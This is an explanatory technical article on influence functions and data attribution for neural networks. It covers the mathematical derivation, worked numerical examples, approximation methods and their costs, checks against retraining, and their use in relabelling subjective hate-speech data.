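# Influence functions as explanations of neural networks, and as feedback for subjective labelling tasks

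## What are influence functions and subjective labelling tasks?

An influence function is a formula for estimating how much a single training example affects a machine-learning model's output for a particular input. Statisticians developed it in the 1970s to study how much one unusual measurement can change the result of a calculation. Since 2017, machine-learning researchers have used it to trace a neural network's predictions back to its training data. Some have also used these estimates to decide which training examples to change, remove or reweight before retraining the model.

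A subjective labelling task is one where competent people can disagree about the right label. Detecting hate speech is the usual example. Others are recognising irony and sarcasm, and classifying stance, which means deciding whether a text supports or opposes a target such as a politician. In *INFFEED*, Banerjee, Sarkar and colleagues (2024) at the Indian Institute of Technology Kharagpur applied influence functions to such tasks. Their method, InfFeed, changes an example's label by a vote among the training examples most influential on it, then trains the model further on the changed labels. They also proposed using influence scores to choose the few examples a person should check in a large machine-labelled batch.

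### How a hate speech classifier learns

A program called a classifier can sort social media posts into three classes: hateful, offensive or normal. Building one requires labelled posts. For *HateXplain*, Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) collected 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab and paid crowd workers to label them. The classifier learns from part of such a collection, called the training set. Developers hold back the rest to test the classifier on posts that weren't used in training.

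The classifier is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. For each post it outputs a probability for every class, and the loss measures how badly those probabilities fit the post's label. With cross-entropy, the usual loss, a probability of 0.9 for the labelled class gives a loss of about 0.1, while a probability of 0.1 gives about 2.3. Training lowers the average loss over the training set by using the gradient, which gives, for each parameter, how fast the loss changes as that parameter increases. The training program adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, recomputes the gradient, and repeats.

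Hardly anyone starts training from scratch. Banerjee and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a language model that Google had already trained on general text, by training it further on labelled posts. To save computation, they froze the first nine of its twelve layers, which by their count left about 14.7 million parameters to adjust.

### Explaining a prediction by its training data

Suppose the finished classifier labels the post "I hate boomers" as hateful, and a moderator wants to know why. Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues discuss this sentence in *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026).

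The most familiar kind of explanation highlights words in the post. LIME, a popular tool for this, varies the input, measures how the output changes, and fits a simple model to the result. Here it might highlight "hate" and "boomers". Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov argue in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) that highlighting can show a developer which words mattered to the model without showing why. Mathew and colleagues give an example of a post that a human annotator had marked as hateful. BERT relied on several of the same words as the annotator but labelled the post only as offensive. The highlighted words don't show where that error came from.

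An influence function instead traces a prediction to the training set, by estimating how the prediction would change if a particular training post had counted for more or been absent. For example, the training set might contain a dozen posts of the form "I hate" followed by the name of a group, all labelled hateful, without which the classifier would have let the boomers post through. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, call the word-based approach feature attribution and the training-based one data attribution. They point out that the two share much of their mathematics, since both track how the output changes when something is perturbed, either the words of the input or the training data.

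The direct way to answer the what-if question is leave-one-out retraining, which means deleting one training post, training the model again, and measuring what changes. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in their survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, note that even a layperson can understand this method and that it works for any kind of model. But it takes too much computation to be practical. Covering a training set of *n* examples takes *n* + 1 training runs, which is more than 15,000 with four-fifths of HateXplain as the training set. That count assumes training is deterministic, but neural network training usually involves chance in the starting values and the order of the examples. Two runs on identical data therefore produce somewhat different models, and this variation can hide one post's effect unless the experimenter averages over many repeats.

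The influence function estimates a training post's effect without retraining the model. It uses gradients and the curvature of the training loss to estimate how fast the loss on the boomers post would start to change if we gave one training post slightly more weight in the average loss. Removing a post takes away its 1/*n* share of the weight, so we can estimate the effect of removal by assuming the loss keeps changing at the same rate.

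### From outliers to neural networks

The mathematics of influence functions comes from robust statistics, which deals with what happens when some of the data are bad. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, studied "essentially the first derivative of an estimator", where an estimator is any rule that turns data into a number. The average is one such rule. A single large enough income can raise a village's average income to any level, but it barely moves the median. Fitting a straight line by least squares has the same weakness as the average. Hammoudeh and Lowd give an example where all the points but one lie along a steep line, and the stray point turns the fitted line almost at right angles to it. Around 1980, the statisticians Dennis Cook and Sanford Weisberg developed related methods for finding the observations that most affect a regression, using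 data sets as small as 24 observations.

Like an average, a trained neural network is the output of a rule applied to data, but it consists of millions of numbers instead of one. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, therefore applied the old formula to neural networks and found ways to approximate it without writing out the enormous matrix it contains. The formula assumes a smooth, bowl-shaped loss with a single lowest point, which neural networks do not have, but Koh and Liang argued from experiments that the estimates are still useful. Researchers still dispute how far that holds, but the approach remains in use. For instance, *Concept Influence* (2026) applies data attribution to language models, where the behaviour to be explained can be anything a researcher can express as a differentiable function of the parameters.

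Koh and Liang tested whether influence functions could find a problem they had deliberately put in the training data. They trained a simple model to predict which diabetic patients would return to hospital within 30 days, using 20,000 patients and 127 facts about each. The data originally included 24 children under ten. Before training, they removed 20 who had not returned, so that three of the remaining four had. The model then misjudged many children in the test set. Inspecting its parameters did not reveal the problem, because 14 other features had larger coefficients than the one for being a child. Influence scores for one misjudged child did, because the four children in the training set were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient.

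### Helpful and harmful examples

An influence score is the estimated rate at which the loss on a chosen input changes as one training example gets more weight. An example with a negative score is helpful, because giving it more weight lowers the loss, and one with a positive score is harmful. In the hospital case, the three children who returned have positive scores for the misjudged child, and the fourth has a negative score. The predicted change in loss from removing an example is its score with the sign flipped, divided by the number of training examples. For example, if a post in a training set of 10,000 has a score of +5, removing it should lower the loss by about 0.0005.

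This is Koh and Liang's convention, and many papers reverse it. For Hammoudeh and Lowd, and for Han and colleagues, a positive score means support. Banerjee and colleagues are inconsistent. They define examples with negative scores as helpful, but later describe a negative score as a sign that people should check a training post for a wrong label.

Whether a training example counts as helpful also depends on which label is used to compute the loss. Han and colleagues use the model's predicted label, so their scores show which training examples support the prediction, whether or not it is correct. Others use the annotators' label. In that case, a training post that pushes the classifier towards labelling "I hate boomers" as hateful is harmful if the annotators labelled the sentence normal, and helpful if they labelled it hateful.

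A helpful example also doesn't need to have the same label as the input it helps. When Koh and Liang examined a network that told dogs from fish, some of the training images that most helped it recognise a particular fish were pictures of dogs. This matters for methods such as InfFeed, which treat the labels of influential examples as votes.

### Labels that people dispute

Some labelling tasks have one right answer. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) gives the example of counting how often the name Susan appears in a document. If two people get different totals, at least one has made a mistake. Khurana and colleagues call a task subjective only if it has several plausible labels. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) lists sentiment, humour, toxicity, emotion, hate speech and irony as examples of subjective tasks.

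Annotators disagree on such tasks for several reasons. The instructions may be vague. The post may lack context. For example, whether a reclaimed slur is hate speech depends on who wrote it. Annotators may also understand a post but judge it differently. Khurana and colleagues give the example of "I hate boomers", where people disagree about whether boomers are a group that hate speech can target. Disagreement that reflects different judgements is called label variation. Annotators also make mistakes through inattention or misreading, and conflicting labels alone do not show which disagreements are mistakes and which are label variation.

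Standard training still needs one label per post, usually chosen by majority vote. Mathew and colleagues had three workers label each post and kept the class that at least two of them chose, so a post with two votes for hateful and one for offensive is labelled hateful. They excluded 919 posts from their analysis because all three workers chose different classes. A label that comes from human annotators, usually after a vote like this, is called a gold label, while a silver label comes from a model or some other automatic method. A gold label doesn't guarantee consensus, because a two-to-one decision enters training exactly as a unanimous one does. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also trains classifiers on soft labels, which keep the split and would record the post with the two-to-one vote as 0.67 hateful and 0.33 offensive.

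Researchers also test classifiers against gold labels, and the choice of metric matters because hateful posts are often rare. In one dataset that Banerjee and colleagues used, only 1,430 of 24,802 tweets are labelled hate speech, so a classifier that never predicted hate speech could still be about 94% accurate.

Macro F1 guards against this. For each class, precision is the share of the classifier's predictions of that class that are correct, and recall is the share of the class's true members that the classifier finds. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, a kind of average that stays low if either is low. Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores over all classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. For example, suppose 10 of 100 posts are hateful and 90 are normal. Classifier A labels everything normal, while classifier B labels 12 posts hateful, 6 of them correctly.

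| | Accuracy | F1, hateful | F1, normal | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 90% | 0 | 0.947 | 0.474 |
| Classifier B | 90% | 0.545 | 0.944 | 0.745 |

For B, precision on the hateful class is 6/12 and recall is 6/10, which gives an F1 of 0.545. The two classifiers have the same accuracy, but their macro F1 scores differ widely. Comparing published macro F1 scores takes care, because Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, found a second formula in use under the same name. It averages precision and recall over the classes before combining them, and the two formulas' results can differ by as much as 0.5. Both formulas also ignore any annotator disagreement that the majority vote discarded. If two out of three annotators called a post hateful, a classifier that agrees with the third is marked wrong.

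### Three claims that need separate evidence

Using influence scores to improve a hate speech classifier involves three claims, and they can come apart.

- **The score predicts retraining.** If the score for a training post implies that deleting it would lower the loss on "I hate boomers", then deleting it and training again should do so. With enough computing power anyone can check.
- **The influential examples explain the prediction.** A score might forecast retraining perfectly and still leave the moderator looking at ten posts with nothing recognisable in common.
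- **Acting on the scores improves the model.** This needs a comparison on held-out posts against simpler ways of spending the same effort, such as checking the posts whose labels the model fits worst.

InfFeed depends most directly on the last of these, where subjective tasks add another difficulty. Banerjee and colleagues describe posts on which annotators disagree as "impure", and propose to give them a silver label chosen by a vote among the influential examples. This could correct a mistaken label, but if the annotators read the post differently, the vote replaces one defensible judgement with another. A more accurate influence score would not show which judgement the classifier should learn.

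## How is influence calculated for a neural network, and what does it cost?

The formula for an influence score takes only a little calculus to derive. Evaluating it for a neural network is harder, because it contains the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The Hessian has one entry for every pair of parameters. Most methods published since 2017 approximate the inverse or avoid using it.

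### Deriving the formula

Let θ stand for all the model's parameters together and ℓ(z, θ) for the loss on an example z. Training looks for the θ that minimises the average loss over the *n* training examples. To see how much one of them matters, we add a small extra weight ε to its loss, so that the quantity to minimise becomes

(1/n) Σ ℓ(zᵢ, θ) + ε ℓ(z, θ)

The best parameters now depend on ε, so we write them as θ(ε). Setting ε to 0 gives the original model, and setting it to −1/n removes the example.

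At a minimum the gradient is zero. For every ε, therefore,

(1/n) Σ ∇ℓ(zᵢ, θ(ε)) + ε ∇ℓ(z, θ(ε)) = 0

where ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters. This is the optimality condition. Now differentiate it with respect to ε and set ε to 0. The first term changes only because the parameters move, and its rate of change is the Hessian *H* times the rate at which they move. The second term contributes ∇ℓ(z), plus a piece that still has ε in front of it and so vanishes. That leaves

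H · dθ/dε + ∇ℓ(z) = 0

and solving for the movement of the parameters gives

dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

By the chain rule, the loss on a test example changes at a rate equal to its own gradient times the rate at which the parameters move:

influence score = −∇ℓ(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

The raised T means we multiply two lists of numbers entry by entry and add up the products, so the score is a single number. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) gives the same derivation but drops the minus sign.

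The gradient ∇ℓ(z) gives the direction and strength of the training example's pull on the parameters. It is close to zero for an example that the model already fits well, so such examples have little influence. The inverse Hessian converts the pull into a change in the parameters. The parameters barely move in directions where the training loss curves steeply, because any movement would raise the loss on the other examples. Koh and Liang describe this as the "resistance" of the other training points. In directions where the loss is nearly flat, the parameters move much further. The last factor, ∇ℓ(test), converts the parameter change into a change in loss on the test input.

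The derivation assumes that training has reached a true minimum, where the gradient is zero. It also assumes that *H* has an inverse and that the loss curves upwards in every direction. Neural networks usually break both assumptions, because developers often stop training early and the loss has directions in which it is flat or curves downwards. Finally, the formula gives a rate of change at ε = 0, so it is exact only for vanishingly small changes in an example's weight. It only approximates the effect of removing an example, which is a change of fixed size.

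### An example to check by hand

Suppose the training data are the numbers 1, 2 and 6. The model has a single parameter θ, and the loss on an example z is ½(θ − z)². The θ that minimises the average loss is the mean, 3. The gradient for each example is θ − z and the second derivative is always 1, so *H* = 1.

For the value 6 the gradient is 3 − 6 = −3, which gives dθ/dε = 3. Removing the 6 means setting ε to −1/3, so the formula predicts that θ moves by −1, from 3 to 2. θ actually moves to 1.5, the mean of 1 and 2.

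Now take a test value of 2. Its gradient is 3 − 2 = 1, so the influence score of the 6 is −1 × 1 × (−3) = +3. The 6 is harmful, and removing it should change the test loss by −3/3 = −1. In fact the loss falls from 0.5 to 0.125, a change of −0.375. The same calculation works for the other two values:

| Value removed | Gradient | Influence score | Predicted change in test loss | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
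| 6 | −3 | +3 | −1 | −0.375 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | +0.333 | +0.625 |
| 1 | 2 | −2 | +0.667 | +1.5 |

The three predictions have the right signs and order, but the wrong sizes. The prediction for the 6 is impossible, because a squared loss of 0.5 can't fall by 1.

Two errors combine here, and one is in the predicted change to the parameter. The formula uses the curvature of the loss over all three examples, but removing an example removes a third of that curvature, so θ moves by 1.5 instead of the predicted 1. In this model the true movement is always *n*/(*n* − 1) times the predicted one, which is 50% more with three examples and 0.01% more with 10,000.

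The other error comes from treating the test loss as a straight line with the slope it has at θ = 3. The real loss flattens out as θ approaches 2, so moving from 3 to 2 lowers it by only 0.5. The parameter then overshoots to 1.5, which raises the loss by 0.125. This error also becomes small when one post among thousands barely moves the parameters, but removing or changing many examples at once can make it large again.

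Changing a label works in much the same way as removing an example. Koh and Liang treat it as shifting weight from the old version of the example to the new one, so the predicted change in test loss is the new version's score minus the old version's, divided by *n*. If we change the 6 to a 3, the new gradient is 0 and the formula predicts that θ moves to 2. This time the prediction for θ is exactly right, because the number of examples and the curvature stay the same. The predicted change in test loss is still −1, while the true change is −0.5.

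### Why the direct calculation fails

*H* is a single number for a model with one parameter, but a matrix with *p*² entries for a model with *p* parameters. Computing those entries takes on the order of *np*² operations, and inverting the matrix takes on the order of *p*³ more, for a total of O(*np*² + *p*³).

Even for Banerjee and colleagues' classifier, which has 14.7 million parameters, the Hessian would have about 216 trillion entries and take up about 860 terabytes at four bytes each. Inverting it would take on the order of 3 × 10²¹ operations.

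### Solving the equation without the matrix

Koh and Liang avoided this by changing the order of multiplication. They first multiply H⁻¹ by the gradient for the test example, which gives a list *s* of *p* numbers. Each training example then requires computing only its own gradient and the dot product of that gradient with *s*. To find *s*, they solve the equation in which *Hs* equals the test gradient.

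To do that, we need to multiply *H* by a list *v* without writing *H* down. The product *Hv*, called a Hessian-vector product, is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move in the direction *v*. We could estimate it by computing the gradient before and after nudging the parameters along *v* and comparing the two. Deep learning software can calculate it exactly with about as much computation as an ordinary gradient.

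The conjugate gradient method uses these products to improve a guess at *s* step by step. It treats solving the equation as finding the *s* that minimises ½*s*ᵀ*Hs* − *v*ᵀ*s*, where *v* is now the test gradient. It would reach the exact answer after *p* steps and often gets close much sooner, but every step goes through the whole training set.

LiSSA, which Naman Agarwal and co-workers first developed for simpler models, samples the training set instead. It extends to matrices the fact that 1/*h* = 1 + (1 − *h*) + (1 − *h*)² + …, for any *h* between 0 and 2. With *h* = 0.5 the running totals are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on towards 2. The matrix version is the recursion

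r₀ = v,  rⱼ = v + (I − H) rⱼ₋₁

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a list unchanged. As *j* grows, *r*ⱼ approaches H⁻¹*v*. At each step LiSSA replaces *H* with the Hessian of one randomly chosen training example, which makes the step cheap but noisy, so the user runs the recursion several times and averages. With *t* steps and *r* repeats, scoring the whole training set for one test example takes on the order of *np* + *rtp* operations.

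Koh and Liang tried this with a simple classifier trained on 55,000 images of handwritten digits. Ten repeats of 5,000 steps gave accurate estimates, even though together they sampled fewer images than the training set contained. A single repeat gave noisier estimates but still found the most influential images.

The recursion is less practical for deep networks because it converges slowly in directions where the curvature is small. With *h* = 0.01, the first hundred terms add up to only 63 of the required 100. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) note in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* that LiSSA often needs thousands of iterations to be accurate. Hammoudeh and Lowd cite reports of several hours for a single test example, and the computation has to be repeated for each new one. At three hours each, 1,000 test posts would take about four months on one machine.

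Andrea Schioppa and co-workers later sped up the calculation by restricting it to the directions in which the curvature is strongest, which they found with an old algorithm called Arnoldi iteration. According to Hammoudeh and Lowd, this made influence functions three to four orders of magnitude faster and usable on an image model with 300 million parameters.

### Damping

If the loss curves downwards in some direction, *h* is negative and LiSSA's sum grows without limit. Koh and Liang therefore approximate the loss around the finished model with a bowl-shaped function. They do this by damping, or adding a small positive number λ to each diagonal entry of the Hessian, which raises the curvature in every direction by λ.

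Many later methods also replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix, which treats the network's output as linear in the parameters and keeps only the curvature from the loss function. This curvature is never negative, but it can be zero, so these methods need damping too.

The choice of λ can change the sign of an influence score. For example, a model might have two parameters, with the training loss having curvature 1 along the first and 0.01 along the second. A training example has the gradient (1, 0.1) and a test example has (1, −0.2). Multiplying by H⁻¹ turns the training gradient into (1, 10). Its dot product with the test gradient is 1 − 2 = −1, so the influence score is +1 and the training example counts as harmful. Adding λ = 0.1 to the curvatures makes them 1.1 and 0.11. The dot product becomes 0.91 − 0.18 = 0.73, so the score is −0.73 and the same example counts as helpful.

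Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that λ is hard to tune because there may be no correct scores to tune it against, and that the solver can diverge if λ is too small.

### A shortlist of neighbours

Even with a fast solver, scoring the training set requires a gradient for every training example. FastIF (Guo et al., 2020) reduces this work by computing influence scores only for the training examples most similar to the test example. It finds them by comparing the lists of numbers that the network uses to represent each text internally. With 15,000 training posts and a shortlist of 1,000, this avoids 93% of the training gradients.

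FastIF also runs the solver's repeats in parallel and comes with recommended solver settings. According to Hammoudeh and Lowd, these settings halve the solver's running time on average. Zhu and Cangelosi describe the overall speed-up as substantial, with little loss of fidelity.

The drawback is that an influential example outside the shortlist never gets a score. This would matter in a case Koh and Liang found with a classifier that told handwritten 1s from 7s. One of the training images that hurt its prediction for a particular 7 was another 7. The model treated the two images as very different, so training on one made it less likely to classify the other as a 7. A search for near neighbours would tend to miss this kind of example.

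### K-FAC and EK-FAC

K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) approximates the curvature with a matrix structured so that a computer can invert it directly, without the solver.

A linear layer multiplies a list of inputs *a* by a matrix of weights to produce its outputs. While computing gradients, the software obtains a list *g* of how the loss would change with each output. For a single input vector, the gradient for the weight connecting input *i* to output *j* is *a*ᵢ times *g*ⱼ.

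K-FAC first ignores the curvature that links different layers, which leaves one block of the matrix per layer. It then assumes that *a* and *g* are statistically independent, so each block can be built from two small matrices. One describes how the layer's inputs vary together, and the other does the same for the output gradients. For a BERT layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, the full block would have about 5.6 trillion entries, while the two small matrices have about 10 million between them. Inverting the small matrices gives the inverse of the whole block.

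EK-FAC refines K-FAC by keeping the directions K-FAC finds but measuring the curvature along each of them from the data, which takes another pass over the training set. The gain may be small. Sindlinger and colleagues trained GPT-2-type language models on up to 5.6 billion tokens (words and word pieces) of text. When they applied the two methods in the same way, the rank correlation between the scores was at least 0.97, so they used plain K-FAC for their main results.

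EK-FAC is popular for large models because one fit serves every test example. Sindlinger and colleagues credit Roger Grosse and co-workers with first applying it to large language models in 2023, and mention later work on models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. The main difficulty is memory. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) note in *Bergson* that without compression the factors need many times more memory than the model's parameters.

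### Compressing the gradients

Storing the training gradients for reuse would take about 880 gigabytes for 15,000 posts and 14.7 million parameters. Random projection shrinks each gradient to, say, 4,096 numbers by multiplying it by a fixed matrix of random numbers. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma (1984) implies that dot products between the shortened gradients stay close to those between the originals. The shortened gradients for all 15,000 posts fit into about 250 megabytes. Scoring a new test post then requires computing and projecting its gradient, and taking the dot product with each stored one.

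TRAK, which Sung Min Park and co-workers introduced in 2023, corrects for curvature after the compression, when the curvature matrix is small enough to invert. It also averages over several trained models or checkpoints, which multiplies the number of gradients it has to compute.

Tyler Chang and co-workers designed TrackStar for the huge text collections used to pretrain language models. It estimates the curvature from the compressed gradients of both training and test examples, and gives less weight to directions that would otherwise dominate the scores. TrackStar uses the labels in the data, which approximates the Hessian less closely than K-FAC's use of labels drawn from the model's predictions.

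TrackStar also scales every gradient to the same length before comparing them. The resulting score lies between −1 and 1 and can rank training examples, but it no longer predicts a change in loss. Sindlinger and colleagues adopt the scaling so that a few examples with very large gradients don't top every list. Someone looking for wrong labels may want those examples, since the model often fits a mislabelled post badly, which gives the post a large gradient.

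### Leaving out the Hessian

The cheapest methods drop the curvature altogether. TracIn, from Garima Pruthi and co-workers in 2020, arrives at this by following the training process. When the training program takes a step on example z, it moves the parameters by −η∇ℓ(z), where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The loss on a test example then changes by about

−η ∇ℓ(test)ᵀ ∇ℓ(z)

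Adding up these changes over all the steps that used z gives an estimate of what z contributed. TracIn's score is this sum without the minus sign. In practice, TracIn uses only a few checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved during training. Gradient similarity is simpler still, because it compares the two gradients only once, on the finished model.

TracIn needs no minimum and no matrix. It does add up each step's immediate effect without following how later steps amplify or undo it.

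Dropping the Hessian makes no difference in the example of the mean, because *H* is 1 there. In the example with two parameters, it makes the harmful training example look helpful, because the plain product of the gradients is 1 − 0.02 = 0.98. Heavy damping has the same effect because, as λ grows, the curvature becomes nearly equal in every direction and the ranking approaches that of gradient similarity.

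When Koh and Liang left the Hessian out of the influence calculation for their classifier of 1s and 7s, every training 7 counted as helpful for a test 7 and every 1 counted as harmful, simply because pixel values are never negative. When they included the Hessian, many of the harmful images were 7s.

### Differentiating through the training run

The influence formula describes a model at the minimum of its training loss, regardless of how training got there. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) instead treats the whole training run as one long calculation and differentiates it. Each training step computes new parameters from the current ones and a batch of examples, so an example's weight enters at every step whose batch contains it. MAGIC works backwards through the steps from the final test loss. At each step, it computes how that loss depends on the weights of the examples in the batch,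 then how it depends on the parameters before the step. Adding up an example's contributions across all steps gives the exact rate at which the test loss changes with that example's weight.

Going backwards through training requires the parameters from every earlier step, which would take too much space to keep. The algorithm behind MAGIC, called REPLAY, saves the states from a few steps and recomputes the others when it needs them. For a run of *T* steps, it holds about log *T* states and computes on the order of *T* log *T* steps. Quirke and colleagues added a variant that recomputes less, with work proportional to *T*, but keeps about √*T* states on disk.

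In practice, MAGIC needs three to five times as much compute for each test example as training the model does. For a small image classifier, one test example took 15 minutes on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre GPU (graphics processor). Ilyas and Engstrom report that TRAK and EK-FAC were 20 to 100 times slower than MAGIC for a single test example. However, their compute barely increases as test examples are added, while MAGIC's rises in proportion.

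Leave-one-out retraining on the hate speech dataset HateXplain takes about 15,000 runs, which cover every test post at once. MAGIC takes three to five runs per test post, so it would need as many runs after 3,000 to 5,000 test posts. It needs far fewer if we only want to know how each training post affects the average loss over a set of test posts, because the average counts as a single test example.

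MAGIC also requires a training process in which small changes in the weights lead to small changes in the gradient it computes, and many standard training recipes need adjustment to meet this requirement. The user must also control the training, so for models such as Llama, whose developers release only the finished parameters, MAGIC is limited to fine-tuning. Because MAGIC fixes the starting values and the order of the data, its scores describe one particular model, not the average over many runs.

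SOURCE, by Juhan Bae and colleagues, is a compromise that divides the training run into a few segments and treats the curvature and gradients as constant within each.

### The methods side by side

In this table, *n* is the number of training examples and *p* the number of parameters.

| Method | What it stores | What it computes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out retraining | Up to *n* + 1 trained models, if kept for reuse | *n* + 1 training runs | Nothing, though chance differences between runs can hide small effects |
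| Exact formula | The full Hessian, *p*² numbers | About *np*² + *p*³ operations | The path training took; the effects of large changes |
| Conjugate gradients, LiSSA | One list of *p* numbers per test example | Many Hessian-vector products per test example, then *n* gradients | As above, plus whatever damping and early stopping of the solver distort |
| FastIF | An internal representation of each training example | The same kind of solver, then gradients for the shortlist only | Every example outside the shortlist |
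| K-FAC, EK-FAC | Two small matrices per layer, plus corrected curvatures for EK-FAC | One or two passes to fit, then *n* gradients | Curvature between layers; dependence between a layer's inputs and its output gradients |
| TRAK, TrackStar | One short list per training example, for each model used | *n* gradients per model, then short multiplications | Detail lost in compression; for TrackStar, also the length of each gradient |
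| TracIn, gradient similarity | A few checkpoints, or only the final model | *n* gradients per checkpoint | Curvature |
| MAGIC | Selected states of the training run | Three to five training runs' worth of work per test example | The effects of large changes; other possible training runs |

Quirke and colleagues advise users to choose the method closest to full differentiation through training that their budget allows, but methods further down the list aren't always less accurate.

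### Software and costs in 2025 and 2026

Few people now need to program these methods themselves. Bergson, a free library from the research group EleutherAI, includes MAGIC, SOURCE, TrackStar and EK-FAC. Kronfluence specialises in K-FAC and EK-FAC. The earlier library *dattri* (2024) offers a wide range of methods, including LiSSA and TracIn, and benchmarks for comparing them on small models.

Quirke and colleagues tested how large a model each library could handle on one machine with eight A100 GPUs. The method made a big difference:

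| Library | Largest model, gradient similarity | Largest model, EK-FAC |
|---|---|---|
| Bergson | 72 billion parameters | 14 billion |
| Kronfluence | 32 billion | 14 billion |
| dattri | 1.5 billion | 0.77 billion |

They also ran MAGIC on a language model with 7 billion parameters, tracing its knowledge of biosecurity to a fine-tuning set of 130 million tokens. To make the computation feasible, they used LoRA, which freezes the model and trains small added matrices instead, leaving far fewer parameters to differentiate. They also averaged over the benchmark questions, which reduced them to a single query.

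Within a few months, *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) went past these limits by running gradient similarity, K-FAC and EK-FAC on a model with 110 billion parameters, using four of Nvidia's newer H200 GPUs. On average across the paper's tests, its library was 3.2 times as fast as the fastest competitor. These runs scored only 512 training sequences, each 512 tokens long. They show that attribution on such a model fits into memory, but scoring all of the model's training data would take far more computation.

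Part of the saving comes from not building the gradients in full. As in K-FAC, a layer's gradient is a sum with one term for each token, the product of that token's inputs and output gradients. The software can store and work with the inputs and output gradients separately, with no loss of accuracy. For a layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, this takes less space when the text is shorter than about 614 tokens. A social media post of 50 tokens needs about 192,000 numbers instead of 2.4 million. For long texts, building the full gradient can be more efficient, so Liu and colleagues' library estimates the resources each option needs for each layer and picks the one that needs less.

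A large training set can be as much of an obstacle as a large model. Sindlinger and colleagues scored samples of 5 million sentences because scoring their full training text would have taken too much computation. In *STRIDE*, Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026) worked with a language model of 1.38 billion parameters trained on 18.2 billion tokens. They estimated from a partial run that LoGRA, a method based on compressed gradients, would take 52.3 hours on a single H100 GPU.

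Their own method, STRIDE, took 9.9 hours and doesn't compute gradients for the model's parameters. It learns small adjustments to the model's internal activity, each imitating the effect of training on one random subset of the data. It then measures how each adjustment changes the loss on a test example. Because the subsets overlap, it can work out which individual examples probably account for the changes, assuming that only a few matter for any one prediction.

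*Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution* (2026) presents another shortcut, RISE, which only runs the model forwards and uses a compressed record of its output layer. Earlier methods also restricted influence to the last layer, and Hammoudeh and Lowd judged their results mixed at best.

A hate speech classifier built on BERT is far smaller than these models and is trained on thousands of posts instead of billions of tokens. Several of these methods can now calculate its scores once with little compute. The amount of compute grows if the scores have to be calculated separately for many posts, or again after each round of label changes, because retraining on the new labels alters the model and therefore every gradient.

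Checking the scores can take much more compute than calculating them. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) uses influence functions to study how language models learn grammar, and checking its scores by retraining took about 5,700 GPU-hours, or nearly eight months on a single GPU. Small classifiers take much less compute to retrain, so they are a practical place to test whether the scores are right.

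## Do influence estimates match what happens when a model is retrained?

For simple models whose loss has a single lowest point, influence scores predict the effect of retraining well. For neural networks, the agreement ranges from nearly perfect to no better than chance. Much of the difference comes from whether researchers retrain from scratch or continue from the finished model, how long they train, and whether they keep the same random seed, the number that determines the starting values and the order of the training examples.

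### How researchers test the estimates

In the simplest test, called leave-one-out retraining, researchers retrain the model without one training example and compare the actual change in test loss with the change predicted by the influence score. Repeating this for 40 training examples gives 40 pairs of predicted and actual changes, and researchers report the correlation between them. Pearson correlation measures how closely the pairs follow a straight line, while Spearman correlation measures only how well the predicted ranking matches the actual one.

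Neither measure shows whether the predicted changes are the right size. In the earlier example with the training values 1, 2 and 6, the predicted changes had the wrong sizes, but the Spearman correlation is 1 and the Pearson correlation is 0.96. A high correlation shows that the scores can rank training examples, but they may still predict poorly how much the loss will change.

Removing one example from thousands often changes a model too little to measure, so many researchers remove random sets instead. Ilyas and Engstrom use this kind of test to compute the linear datamodeling score (LDS). They draw many random sets, each containing, for example, 1% of the training data, and train a model without each set. They record each model's loss on a test input and predict the same loss by adding up the estimated effects of the removed examples. The LDS is the Spearman correlation between the predicted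 and actual losses, which they average over many test inputs.

### From logistic regression to deep networks

Koh and Liang ran the one-example test on a logistic regression model that classified handwritten digits. Logistic regression has no hidden layers, and its loss is bowl-shaped, as the formula requires. They chose a test image that the model misclassified, then removed the 500 training images with the largest scores, one at a time. The predicted and actual changes matched closely.

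They then tested a convolutional network, a kind of neural network designed for images, with 2,616 parameters. It had not reached a minimum after 500,000 training steps, so they used damping. Across the 100 most influential training images, the Pearson correlation between estimated and actual effects was 0.86. This is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy because the network was tiny, only the images with the largest scores were tested, and retraining continued from the finished model for 30,000 steps instead of starting from scratch.

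Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) found in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* that predicted effects for sets of examples correlate strongly with the actual effects but are consistently too small. One reason is that removing examples also removes their curvature, as in the example of the mean, where removing a fifth of the data would move the parameter 25% further than predicted. They showed mathematically that neither the correlation nor the underestimation has to hold in general, and left neural networks as an open question.

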